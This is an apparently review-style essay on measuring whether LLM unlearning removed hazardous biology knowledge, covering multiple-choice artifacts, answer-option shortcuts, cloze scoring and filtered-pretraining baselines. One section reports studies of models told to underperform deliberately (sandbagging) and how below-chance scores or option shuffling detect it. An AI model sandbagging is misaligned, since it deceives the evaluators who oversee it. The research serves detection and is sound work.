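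In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning worked and misses damage to the model's written answers. When Feng and colleagues tested an unlearned model with a computer-optimised prompt, it scored 53.9% on WMDP biology if they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% if they checked what it wrote. Guessing would score about 25%, so a tester who looked only at the second figure would see almost no sign of knowledge.

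Finally, a model can score near 25% by choosing the same letter every time. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) report an example in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, which is not about unlearning. They compressed Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, by restricting most of its weights to three values. The compressed model scored 22.97% on MMLU and answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions.

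That score is almost no evidence of what the model knew. A simple classifier, trained to predict the correct answers from the model's internal states, reached 26.7% on the compressed model and 43.8% on the original. The knowledge did seem to be mostly gone, at least from those states, but the letter score could not have shown this, because a model with all its knowledge intact and the same bias toward answering "A" would have scored the same.

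To guard against this, Malik and colleagues credit a model with a real ability on a task only if it scores at least two standard errors above both random guessing and always giving the most common answer. They also require a high enough balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracies on the questions whose correct answer is A, B, C and D. A model that always answers "A" gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the other three, so its balanced accuracy is 25%.

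### What a score below chance shows

Some papers count a score well below 25% as better forgetting than a score at chance. *Unlearners Can Lie* treats lower accuracy as stronger unlearning, with no lower limit. *EvoMU* (2026) uses one minus the accuracy as its forgetting score, so a model that got 10% of the questions right would score 0.90, while a blind guesser would score 0.75.

Psychologists draw nearly the opposite conclusion from below-chance scores. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) describes how clinicians test whether a patient is faking memory loss. They ask questions with two possible answers, and a patient with no memory of the material would get about half of them right. A patient who does significantly worse must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

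The argument is weaker with four options, because an answer that is always wrong still leaves three possibilities. Each wrong answer provides only about 0.4 of the 2 bits needed to identify the right one, though that is more than a blind guess provides.

Luck has to be ruled out first, which on the WMDP biology questions takes a score below about 22.6%. But ruling out luck isn't enough, as the compressed model that kept answering "A" shows. It scored 22.97% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, where the margin for luck is only 0.7 points, so its score was reliably below the 25% expected by chance. This is probably because A is the correct answer to slightly fewer than a quarter of the questions.

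Cacioli also tested whether a score below chance can reveal that a model is hiding its knowledge. Three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters were told to underperform deliberately on questions with ten options, where chance is 10%. None scored below chance in any of the four subjects. Two largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse, dropping from 27.4% to 16.6% in physics, mainly because it favoured the letters E and F. Its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions where E was correct.

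The two models that had ignored the instruction did avoid right answers when given a more specific one, to pick the least likely option. Qwen-2.5-7B then scored 2.4% in economics and Phi-3.5-mini scored 3.0%. A score that low is strong evidence that a model can recognise the right answer, but failing to score that low is very weak evidence that it can't. Llama-3-8B stayed above 10% throughout, even though it gave wrong answers to some questions it could answer.

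Shuffling the options lets a tester distinguish a habit of picking certain letters from real avoidance of the correct answer. If the model keeps choosing the same letters, it is following position, and if its choices move with the text, it is responding to content. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) applies this check to models told to underperform, and acknowledges that a sufficiently capable model could imitate both the accuracy and the letter distribution of a model that was guessing.

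## Test questions that can be answered without the knowledge

The 25% chance level assumes that anyone who doesn't know an answer picks an option at random. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option, without reading the question, scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. After the correction for guessing, someone who followed this rule would appear to know 28% of the answers.

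The longest option is often right, probably because question writers add details to the correct answer to make sure it is true and take less care over the wrong ones. Some newer tools guard against this. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a program that writes questions about MRI scans in multiple sclerosis, rejects a question if the correct option is noticeably longer than the others.

Unlearned models don't necessarily pick the longest option. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU, far less than it would have scored by doing so every time. A score of 25% is a rather odd target for unlearning, because a model that had lost only the hazardous facts could still read the options and use clues in them, and might well score higher. A score close to 25% may therefore mean that unlearning has also disrupted how the model handles these questions.

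### Answering from the options alone

A tester can look for clues of every kind by deleting the question and asking the model to choose from the four options alone. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) introduced this test for prompted language models. Earlier researchers had trained special models on incomplete questions for the same purpose.

One study tested four models on three general benchmarks, giving them only the answer choices and not the question. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did significantly better than it would have done by always giving the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama-2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have given the answers away.

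O'Brien and colleagues ran the same test on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Correcting the first figure for chance gives

(0.5467 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.40

The formula would therefore credit a model that never saw the questions with knowing about 40% of the answers.

One possible explanation is that the models had memorised the benchmark, which has been public since March 2024. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 to check for this, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023. Llama 3.3 still had the highest score of the three, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause.

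Balepur and colleagues had tested for memorisation more directly on their general benchmarks. They showed models the question but made the options useless, for instance by leaving them blank or putting the correct answer in all four. A model could then do well only if it had memorised the right letter, and hardly any scored better than they would have by always choosing the most common letter. They recommend publishing options-only scores next to ordinary ones, as a stricter baseline than always choosing the most common answer.

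### Why success without the question is not always a trick

A model could pick the right option without seeing the question in several ways. It might generally prefer certain phrases, or it might compare the options and choose the one that differs from the rest, such as the only even number. It might also infer the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked Llama-2 to guess the missing question and then answer its own guess. They examined 43 school science questions for which Llama-2 chose the right option and guessed a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these, the guessed question had the same meaning as the real one.

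Newer models more often answer correctly from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models this way in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, or tried to infer the question. When a model tried to infer the question, its version matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

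The researchers treat a model's written reasoning as soft evidence, because it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. But they also changed one question to test an explanation. The question asked which item could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, on the grounds that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. The clue in this question was shallow, and making the options more alike removed it.

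O'Brien and colleagues audited WMDP with three models that had not undergone unlearning, and models of that size have a good deal of biology knowledge. Even without the question, such a model can rule out an option that makes a false claim about biology, but doing so uses some of the knowledge that WMDP is supposed to measure. The options-only scores therefore set an upper limit on what shallow clues contributed for these models. The 46% score from always picking the longest option is lower but easier to interpret, because knowledge can't have contributed to it.

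*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using a shortcut and inferring the question. Its program has three leading models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and their guess doesn't match the real question. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that picks the can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, but one that infers that the question is about recycling has more or less answered it as intended.

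The best automatic judge in *BenchMarker* agreed with human reviewers on 82% of the questions they checked for shortcuts, so its verdicts are useful but far from perfect. *BenchMarker* covers 12 benchmarks, not including WMDP. The WMDP audit didn't apply the extra condition, so some of the questions it classified as shortcuts probably test knowledge reasonably well.

### The robust subset

O'Brien and colleagues classified a question as a shortcut question if all three models answered it correctly from the answer options alone. They found 405 such questions, or 31.8% of the biology test. If the models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions. If each model had kept its actual score but its correct answers had been independent of the other models', all three would have been right on about 179. The much larger overlap shows that the same questions were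 easy for all three models, because of either clues in the options or knowledge the models share.

Removing these questions leaves 868, which O'Brien and colleagues call the robust subset. The published figures are enough to calculate how well the same three models do on this subset without seeing the questions. Llama 3.3's score of 54.67% on the full set corresponds to 696 correct answers. Of these, 405 were on the removed questions, so it got 291 of the remaining 868 right.

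| Model, shown only the options | Correct out of 1,273 | Correct out of the remaining 868 | Score on the robust subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 696 | 291 | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 654 | 249 | 28.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 638 | 233 | 26.8% |

A blind guesser would score 25% on average, but on 868 questions luck could move the score by about 2.9 points either way. OLMo 2's score is within that range, Llama 4 Scout's is just outside it and Llama 3.3's is far outside. The selection lowers all three scores slightly, because it removes every question that all three models guessed correctly. Three blind guessers would average about 23.8% on the remaining questions.

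The robust subset therefore has far fewer usable clues than the full test, but it still has some. A model that sees the questions and scores 33% on this subset has done no better than Llama 3.3 did without seeing them.

These scores may also understate how many clues remain, because O'Brien and colleagues selected the questions using the same three models. A different model, or one with special training, may find clues that these models missed. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 87% on held-back questions from HellaSwag. When they repeated the experiment on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to reduce such problems, it scored 93%. GoldenSwag had looked better than HellaSwag under options-only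 prompting, but the trained model's score shows that many clues remained.

This result isn't direct evidence about WMDP, and HellaSwag is an unusually bad case. The same kind of training gave only 39% on MMLU, which consists largely of questions from human exams. Still, the result means testers can't use an options-only prompt to show that a set of questions is free of clues. This matters most when they train a model on some of the questions before testing it on the rest, since the model may learn what correct answers tend to look like.

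Writing new options doesn't reliably solve the problem either. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, raised the number of options from four to ten with the help of a language model. *BenchMarker* reports that this lowered scores as intended but also introduced implausible wrong options and questions with more than one right answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained their small model on MMLU-Pro's options alone, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

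The questions left after filtering may also differ from the removed ones in content and difficulty, as *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) notes about filtered benchmarks in general. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, given the WMDP questions as usual, scores 89.14% on the shortcut questions and 64.63% on the robust ones. Clues could explain this gap of more than 24 points, but the shortcut questions could also involve easier biology. If they cover more widely known facts, knowledgeable models would do well on them whether or not the question is included.

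### Cloze scoring

Another way to remove clues is to hide the list of options. In cloze scoring, the tester's program shows the model only the question and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as the next piece of text. For example, if the question is which chess opening starts with 1.e4 c5, the program calculates the probability of "the Sicilian Defence" and of each of the three wrong openings. The most probable one counts as the model's answer. The model processes each answer separately, so it can't compare the options or look for the odd one out.

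Longer answers need an adjustment. A model predicts text in small pieces, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so long answers almost always come out as less probable. The program therefore averages over the pieces:

score(a) = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of pieces in answer a, and each p is the probability of one piece given the question and the pieces before it. Suppose one answer has two pieces with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and another has six pieces with a probability of 0.4 each. The short answer as a whole has a probability of 0.1, and the long one about 0.004. After averaging, the long answer scores higher, because the geometric mean of its pieces' probabilities is 0.40, compared with 0.32 for the short one.

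The adjustment removes the automatic penalty for length, but a long answer may still have an advantage if its later words are easy to predict from its earlier ones.

Some questions make no sense without their answer options. If a question asks which of the following openings is the most aggressive, a model could name a good opening that isn't among the options. An option such as "both A and C" means nothing by itself. O'Brien and colleagues used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to find such questions. It identified 197, or about 15% of the biology test, and removing them left 1,076 for cloze scoring. They built this subset from the full test, so it may include many of the 405 shortcut questions, but the scoring method makes it stricter.

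O'Brien and colleagues then ran several existing open-weight models on the full test and on both subsets. The table shows four of them.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | Robust subset (868) | Cloze subset (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 56.45% | 45.35% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 53.69% | 38.10% |

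Llama 3.1's score falls by 26 points between the first column and the last, and Tulu-3 overtakes it under cloze scoring. Nobody had applied unlearning to any of these models, and each had the same weights throughout, so none of the drops reflects a loss of knowledge. If one paper reported 72% on the full test before unlearning and another reported 46% on the cloze subset after unlearning, a reader who compared the two would wrongly conclude that unlearning had a large effect.

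### A letter, a text or a written answer

Cloze scoring is one of three common ways to score a model's answer. The standard WMDP procedure instead compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters, and the third way is to let the model write freely and check its answer. Letter scoring is still used, for example in *Unlearners Can Lie*. It is the easiest of the three to score well on, because the model sees every option and only has to give one letter a higher probability than the others.

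The choice of answer format can determine the result. Feng and colleagues found that the same unlearned model scored 53.9% when it answered by letter and 26.3% when it wrote out its answers. They saw a similar gap after training unlearned models further. Letter scores returned to about their original level, but answer-text scores did not, particularly in models unlearned with NPO.

Feng and colleagues also compared RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B, using the first 100 questions from each WMDP domain. For each question, they searched for the shortest added text that made the model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was short enough. When the correct letter only had to be more probable than the other three letters, both methods reduced the success rate slightly. When it had to be the model's most probable next token, both reduced the rate greatly. When the model had to write out the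 answer, RMU reduced the rate in biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above that of the original model. Depending on the format, a reader could conclude that the two methods work about equally well or that NPO makes matters worse. With only 100 questions per domain, the smaller differences are uncertain.

Fan and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Multiple-choice accuracy was almost equal after each, at 28% for NPO and 27% for RMU. The researchers then asked open questions and used a separate model to judge whether each written answer implied the correct one. The original model's answers did so 70% of the time, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. Two other automatic judges gave different percentages but the same order.

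Part of NPO's large advantage on this measure comes from damage to the model. Fan and colleagues show one question on which both unlearned models changed from the correct letter to the same wrong letter. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced an ungrammatical sentence fragment. After NPO, the model gave all four letters similarly low scores and gave malformed text much higher ones. RMU left the scores closer to the original pattern but changed the ranking of the letters. The model also scored lower on MMLU after NPO (46%) than after RMU (60%). A model that can't write a coherent sentence will fail open questions on any subject, whatever facts remain in its weights, so the 2% doesn't measure how much knowledge survived.

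Free-form answers used to be hard to grade on a large scale, which is one reason multiple choice became standard. Chandak and colleagues argue that they no longer are. In their method, called answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model checks it against the correct one. They tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can verify the answers. A checking model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 for agreement with the program, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice and the program disagreed, multiple choice gave the model credit for a problem it had failed to solve in writing.

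Answer matching needs questions with one specific answer, so it would have to exclude many of the same questions as cloze scoring. The 0.97 figure also comes from mathematics, where answers are short and exact, but Chandak and colleagues found close agreement with human graders on two benchmarks covering other subjects, including science.

### Answers that nobody can read

When a model writes its own answer to a multiple-choice question, the tester has to decide how to score replies that don't contain an answer. Unlearned models produce many such replies. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) asked Zephyr-7B, after unlearning with RMU, to answer with a letter. Only 40% of its replies were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers gave each reply in the wrong format a score of 25%,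 as if the model had guessed blindly.

The same replies can produce three very different results:

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 0.40 × 0.40 | 16% |
| Give them 25% | 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 | 31% |
| Leave them out | 0.40 | 40% |

A reader might conclude from the first figure that the model is deliberately avoiding the right answers, from the second that nearly all the knowledge has been removed, and from the third that much of it remains.

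*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports the first and third kinds of score for the same unlearning method on Zephyr-7B. The model got 14.6% of all the WMDP biology questions right, and 39.1% of those it answered, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions. Its overall score is well below 25% because it left most of the questions unanswered, and nothing suggests that it recognised the right answers and avoided them.

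Giving an unreadable reply 25% assumes that the model doesn't know the answer, which is part of what the test should find out. Leaving such replies out assumes that the questions a model answers are typical of the whole test. They may not be, since a model might keep answering the questions furthest from the forbidden subject. This is a serious problem when few answers remain. After a different unlearning method, Llama-3-8B got 3.0% of the biology questions right overall but 59.4% of those it answered, so it answered only about one question in twenty.

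In their 2024 options-only experiments, Balepur and colleagues also gave invalid replies a score of 25%. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with those replies counted as wrong. This check is easy to run and can completely change the result for an unlearned model.

### What stricter formats miss

Hiding the options removes clues, but it also makes the test harder for a model that has the knowledge. Many people who can't remember the name of a chess opening would recognise it in a list. Similarly, if unlearning has weakened a fact but not erased it, a model may choose the right answer only when the options are shown. Cloze scoring or free answers could then miss the remaining knowledge.

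Cloze scoring also measures the probability of one particular wording. A model that has learned which opening starts with 1.e4 c5 may assign probability to "the Sicilian" or "a Sicilian Defence", leaving less for the exact text in the test. The score then understates the model's knowledge.

The results for ordinary models suggest that these losses are large. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.63% on the robust subset, where most of the known shortcuts are gone, and 46.28% under cloze scoring. The 18-point gap is inexact because the two subsets contain different questions, but the remaining shortcuts are unlikely to explain all of it. Some of it probably comes from knowledge that the model can use only when it sees the options, for example to rule out three it knows are false.

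Lower scores before unlearning also leave less room to detect a change. Gemma-3 4B Instruct scores 63.86% on the full test, so losing all its knowledge and guessing blindly would lower its score by 39 points. Under cloze scoring it starts at 38.10%, and the same loss would produce a drop of only 13 points. Chance can shift a score on 1,076 questions by about 2.6 points either way. A complete loss would still be detectable, but a partial loss in a weak model could easily be too small to distinguish from chance.

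Some recent work avoids right-or-wrong scoring for this reason. *RepSelect* (2026) narrows WMDP biology to the 189 questions best suited to targeted unlearning. To see whether knowledge returns, it tracks the average probability that the model gives to each piece of the correct answer on 95 of them. This measure can detect changes too small to alter which option the model ranks first. But the probability of the correct answer also falls if unlearning has made the model worse at predicting text in general, and without a comparison with the wrong answers, this looks the same as a loss of the knowledge.

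Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results from several formats together. A high score in any format needs an explanation, and the options-only test can help show whether clues are enough to explain it. Low scores in the strict formats are good evidence that a model won't supply the answer by itself, but weaker evidence that it is harmless, because someone could collect possible answers elsewhere and ask the model to choose among them.

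## Comparison with a model that never saw the material

Stricter question formats reduce what a model can gain from clues, but they don't show what a model without the hazardous knowledge would score. The direct way to find out is to train such a model and give it the same test. Its score reflects the combined effect of clues, general science knowledge and luck, so it replaces the 25% expected from random guessing as the baseline.

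Suppose an unlearned model scores 35% on a test where chance is 25%. If a model that never saw the material also scores 35%, the ten points above chance are no evidence of retention. If it scores 27%, retention is the obvious candidate to explain the eight-point difference. The two models must be about equally capable in other respects, because a model that reads and reasons better will also guess better from clues in the questions.

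### From deletion requests to invented authors

The comparison comes from research on privacy. Triantafillou and colleagues trace the term "unlearning" to work by Cao and Yang in 2015, and most early research concerned people's legal right to have their data deleted. A company that has trained a model on somebody's data can comply fully by training a new model on the rest of its training data. Unlearning aims for the same result at a lower cost, so researchers judge an unlearned model by comparing it with the retrained one.

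Two training runs on the same data don't produce identical weights, because chance affects the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as an equality between distributions: the unlearned models that the procedure could produce must have the same distribution as the models that retraining could produce. A relaxed definition from 2021, which Triantafillou and colleagues reproduce, tolerates a small difference. For every set R of possible weights,

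Pr(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(unlearned model is in R) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical.

Neither definition requires wrong answers, since the retrained model may get a question right by generalising from other data. A related measure, the memorisation score, makes this concrete:

memorisation = P(correct after training with the example) − P(correct after training without it)

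A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" gets a high score, because a model would call it a chair only if it had seen that label. An ordinary photograph of a cat gets a score near zero, because the other cat pictures teach the same thing. The same subtraction can be applied to a whole subject. The original model's test score minus the score of a model never trained on the removed material estimates how much the original model gained from that material.

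TOFU, the 2024 test about fictitious authors, avoids the need to repeat a language model's pretraining. *ICCU* explains that the fictitious authors are absent from the pretraining data, so researchers first have to fine-tune a model on them. They then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the material. Fine-tuning a second copy of the pretrained model on only the remaining authors takes little extra computation and produces a model that never saw the removed material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a retrained model of this kind in its experiments with Llama 2.

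This shortcut doesn't work for hazardous knowledge, because models learn that knowledge in pretraining. To get a model that never saw hazardous biology, researchers have to pretrain one from scratch on data without that subject.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, made this comparison using models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens (small pieces of text). The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion, used in a final training stage called annealing, were half web text and half more specialised material, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and practice questions. The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it scored above 50% on WMDP biology, so that there would be some knowledge to remove.

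The filter had two stages. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set and checked that each was relevant, which left 6,178 terms. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. In the second stage, a small language model trained on labelled examples classified each flagged document by whether it was actually about the unwanted subject.

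The strong filter uses only the first stage and discards every document that stage flags. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way but adds the second stage for the annealing data, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained the filtered models on the same total number of tokens as the unfiltered one, so they repeated a little of the remaining text.

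The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The first four columns cover WMDP biology, including the robust subset, which leaves out the known shortcut questions, and the cloze subset, in which the models don't see the answer options.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust subset | Cloze subset | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
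| Strong filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Weak filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 | 26.77 | 44.82 |

The three models appear about equally capable in general, judging by the MMLU column. Their averages over four general tests were also close, at 56.05% for the unfiltered model, 55.53% with the strong filter and 57.88% with the weak one.

Some of the robust scores differ by less than one percentage point elsewhere in *Deep Ignorance*. For example, another table lists the strong-filter model at 35.37%. These differences don't affect the comparison.

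### Reading a score against the new reference

The strong-filter model scores almost 40% on the full test, although its developers removed every document they could identify on the subject. Correcting for guessing would give an estimate that it knows 20% of the answers. The unfiltered model scores 27.8 points above chance and the strong-filter model 14.9, so more than half of the unfiltered model's apparent knowledge doesn't depend on the removed documents.

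Results are similar on the robust subset, where both filtered models score about 34%, well above the roughly 28% that luck could explain on 868 questions. Llama 3.3 70B got nearly the same score from the answer options alone, without seeing the questions, so clues in the options could account for the result, though the filtered models are much smaller and may not use clues as well. Cloze scoring, which hides the options, supports this explanation, because both filtered models then score within the range of blind guessing.

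The strong filter lowered the score on the shortcut questions by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the robust subset. This is surprising because filtering should hardly matter if models answered the shortcut questions purely from clues. Many of these questions therefore seem to depend on biology that the filter removed. Alternatively, a model may need some familiarity with the subject to notice the clues. In either case, testers who drop the shortcut questions also lose some of the evidence about knowledge.

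These results change how to read a score after unlearning. If unlearning lowered the unfiltered model's score to 40%, the model would be doing about as well as one that had never seen the material, yet the 25% criterion would count this as a failure, with more than half of the knowledge intact. The score would no longer be evidence that the facts remained in the weights, though it wouldn't prove they were gone, since a model can suppress some answers and guess others.

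A model that scored 25% on this test would be about 15 points below one that never saw the material, so it must have lost something besides the hazardous facts or be avoiding certain answers.

Unlearning often produces such scores. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), Llama-3-8B scored 24.98% on WMDP biology after RMU and 26.08% after SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO. Nobody has trained a version of Llama-3-8B without the hazardous material, but Llama-3-8B is a stronger model than O'Brien and colleagues', so such a version would probably score at least as well as theirs from clues and general science. Although the RMU and SimNPO scores were nearly equal, RMU held up much better against prompts designed to extract the knowledge. The same experiments found severe damage to harmless knowledge close to the forbidden subject, and MMLU's biology questions were too coarse to detect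 it.

*Deep Ignorance* makes a more direct comparison, because O'Brien and colleagues also applied an unlearning method to their unfiltered model. They used circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes text on the forbidden subject. The treated model scored slightly lower on multiple choice than the filtered models, which had never learned the material, but slightly higher on the cloze questions.

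The difference was clearer when the researchers gave the models text containing the answers. With the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, but the models with circuit breaking still failed. A model that only lacks a fact should find it in a passage, so this failure is a sign that circuit breaking interferes with the whole subject. This interference may be a useful safeguard, but it makes a low score poor evidence that the facts are gone.

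### Ruling out unfamiliarity with the test

The filtered models might have done worse because the filter removed practice questions along with the biology, leaving the models less familiar with multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work that found that familiarity with a test's format explains much of the difference in performance between models.

To check whether unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions caused the gap, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained terms from their list. On the robust subset, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weak-filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap stayed at almost 10 points. If unfamiliarity had caused the gap, the weak-filter model should have gained more.

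This is good evidence on the format, and the result makes sense because both models had already seen millions of practice questions during annealing. The check didn't include the strong-filter model. It also didn't cover familiarity with the style of biology texts, which mattered in another experiment.

In that experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-set papers to make their contents false, then mixed the results into the annealing data. They hoped this would reduce the models' knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. False statements shouldn't teach a model true facts, and the researchers suspect that the text's biological style made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. The score of a model that never saw the hazardous material can therefore change with its other training data, even when its hazardous knowledge stays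 the same.

### Errors in the filter

The comparison depends on how thoroughly the filter removed the unwanted material from the model's training data. In a test mostly on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the list of terms caught about 98% of the documents on the unwanted subject. Its performance on the web as a whole is less certain, because nobody has labelled hundreds of millions of web pages to check. If the filter missed relevant text, the model may have learned some of the facts, and its score would then be higher than that of a model that never saw the material.

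Filters also remove too much. In the same tests, only 58% of the documents flagged by the list were about the unwanted subject, and this fell to 44% when the researchers added ordinary web documents. Even the weak filter, with its second stage, removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Losing these does little harm, but many of the other removed documents were ordinary medical papers.

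A filtered model may lack general biology that an ideally unlearned model would keep. It would then score too low for a fair comparison, and an unlearned model with no hazardous knowledge could beat it and appear to have retained some. *Beyond Data Filtering* shows how much a filtered model's knowledge depends on how broadly the developer filters. Its experiments removed biology from the Wikipedia articles used to train a model with 254 million parameters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. The strong filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, because these were the most likely to contain biology. Both resulting models count as never trained on biology, but the strongly filtered one also lacks what those other articles taught.

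The two kinds of error push the reference score in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel out. Comparing several filters is one way to judge their effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained four filtered models with different combinations of the two stages. The models scored from 33.99% to 36.75% on the robust subset and from 24.44% to 26.77% on the cloze subset. The choice of filter made little difference here, but all four filters relied on the same list of terms and would share its gaps.

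### One model out of many

Exact unlearning is defined by comparison with a distribution of retrained models, but researchers who work with large models can usually afford to train only one. O'Brien and colleagues released one model for each combination of filters, so their results don't show how much the score would vary if they repeated the training.

Research on image classifiers, which take little computing power to retrain, suggests that chance can strongly affect the results. *SUPREME* (2026) repeated its experiments with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. With one unlearning method, accuracy on the forgotten material averaged 49 points below that of the retrained model, with a standard deviation of 34 points. A single run could have shown almost anything from a close match to a complete failure. This variation also includes the random choice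 of what to forget and chance within the unlearning method, not only differences between retrained models. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) recommends training several original models and applying unlearning to each, because repeating only the unlearning step misses the variation from training.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, raise a deeper problem. Developers train language models in stages, and two models that have seen the same data in a different order end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues consider "local" unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent, which use only the forget set. In a simplified linear model, they show that each step of gradient ascent enlarges the difference between two such models:

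Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

Δ₀ is the initial difference between the models' weights, Δₜ is the difference after t steps, I is the identity matrix, and M depends on the forget set and the step size. Any part of the difference that M acts on grows exponentially. After enough steps, the two models are too far apart for both to match the same retrained model.

The researchers saw the same tendency in real language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each model on the same four datasets in different orders, then used the same method to make every copy unlearn one of the datasets. Accuracy on a mathematics test differed by more than 20% depending on the order. Copies that had learned that dataset last were generally the slowest to unlearn it.

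Yu and colleagues conclude that matching a retrained model is an "ill-posed" target for local methods. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use a retain set, such as RMU. It also concerns whether a method can reliably reach the target, so the test score of a model never trained on the material is still a useful baseline for ignorance. But a small difference from that baseline in either direction should carry little weight, since two equally legitimate training histories could produce one.

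### Whether the retrained model is a gold standard

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, use retrained models throughout but write that such a model "is not a gold-standard oracle". The remaining data may contain information related to what was removed, the result depends on the training recipe used, and other models trained without the forget set could be equally valid.

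The experiments used models that answer questions about images. Each original model was fine-tuned on 1,000 questions, and its reference on the same questions minus the 100 in the forget set. The original models answered 95–100% of those 100 questions correctly. The references still answered 77–85% correctly, because they could work out most of the answers without training on them. A method that reduced the score to 25% would therefore have overshot the reference score by more than 50 points.

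Khan and colleagues measured how far each of 234 unlearned models was from its reference:

D = |F − F*| + |R − R*|

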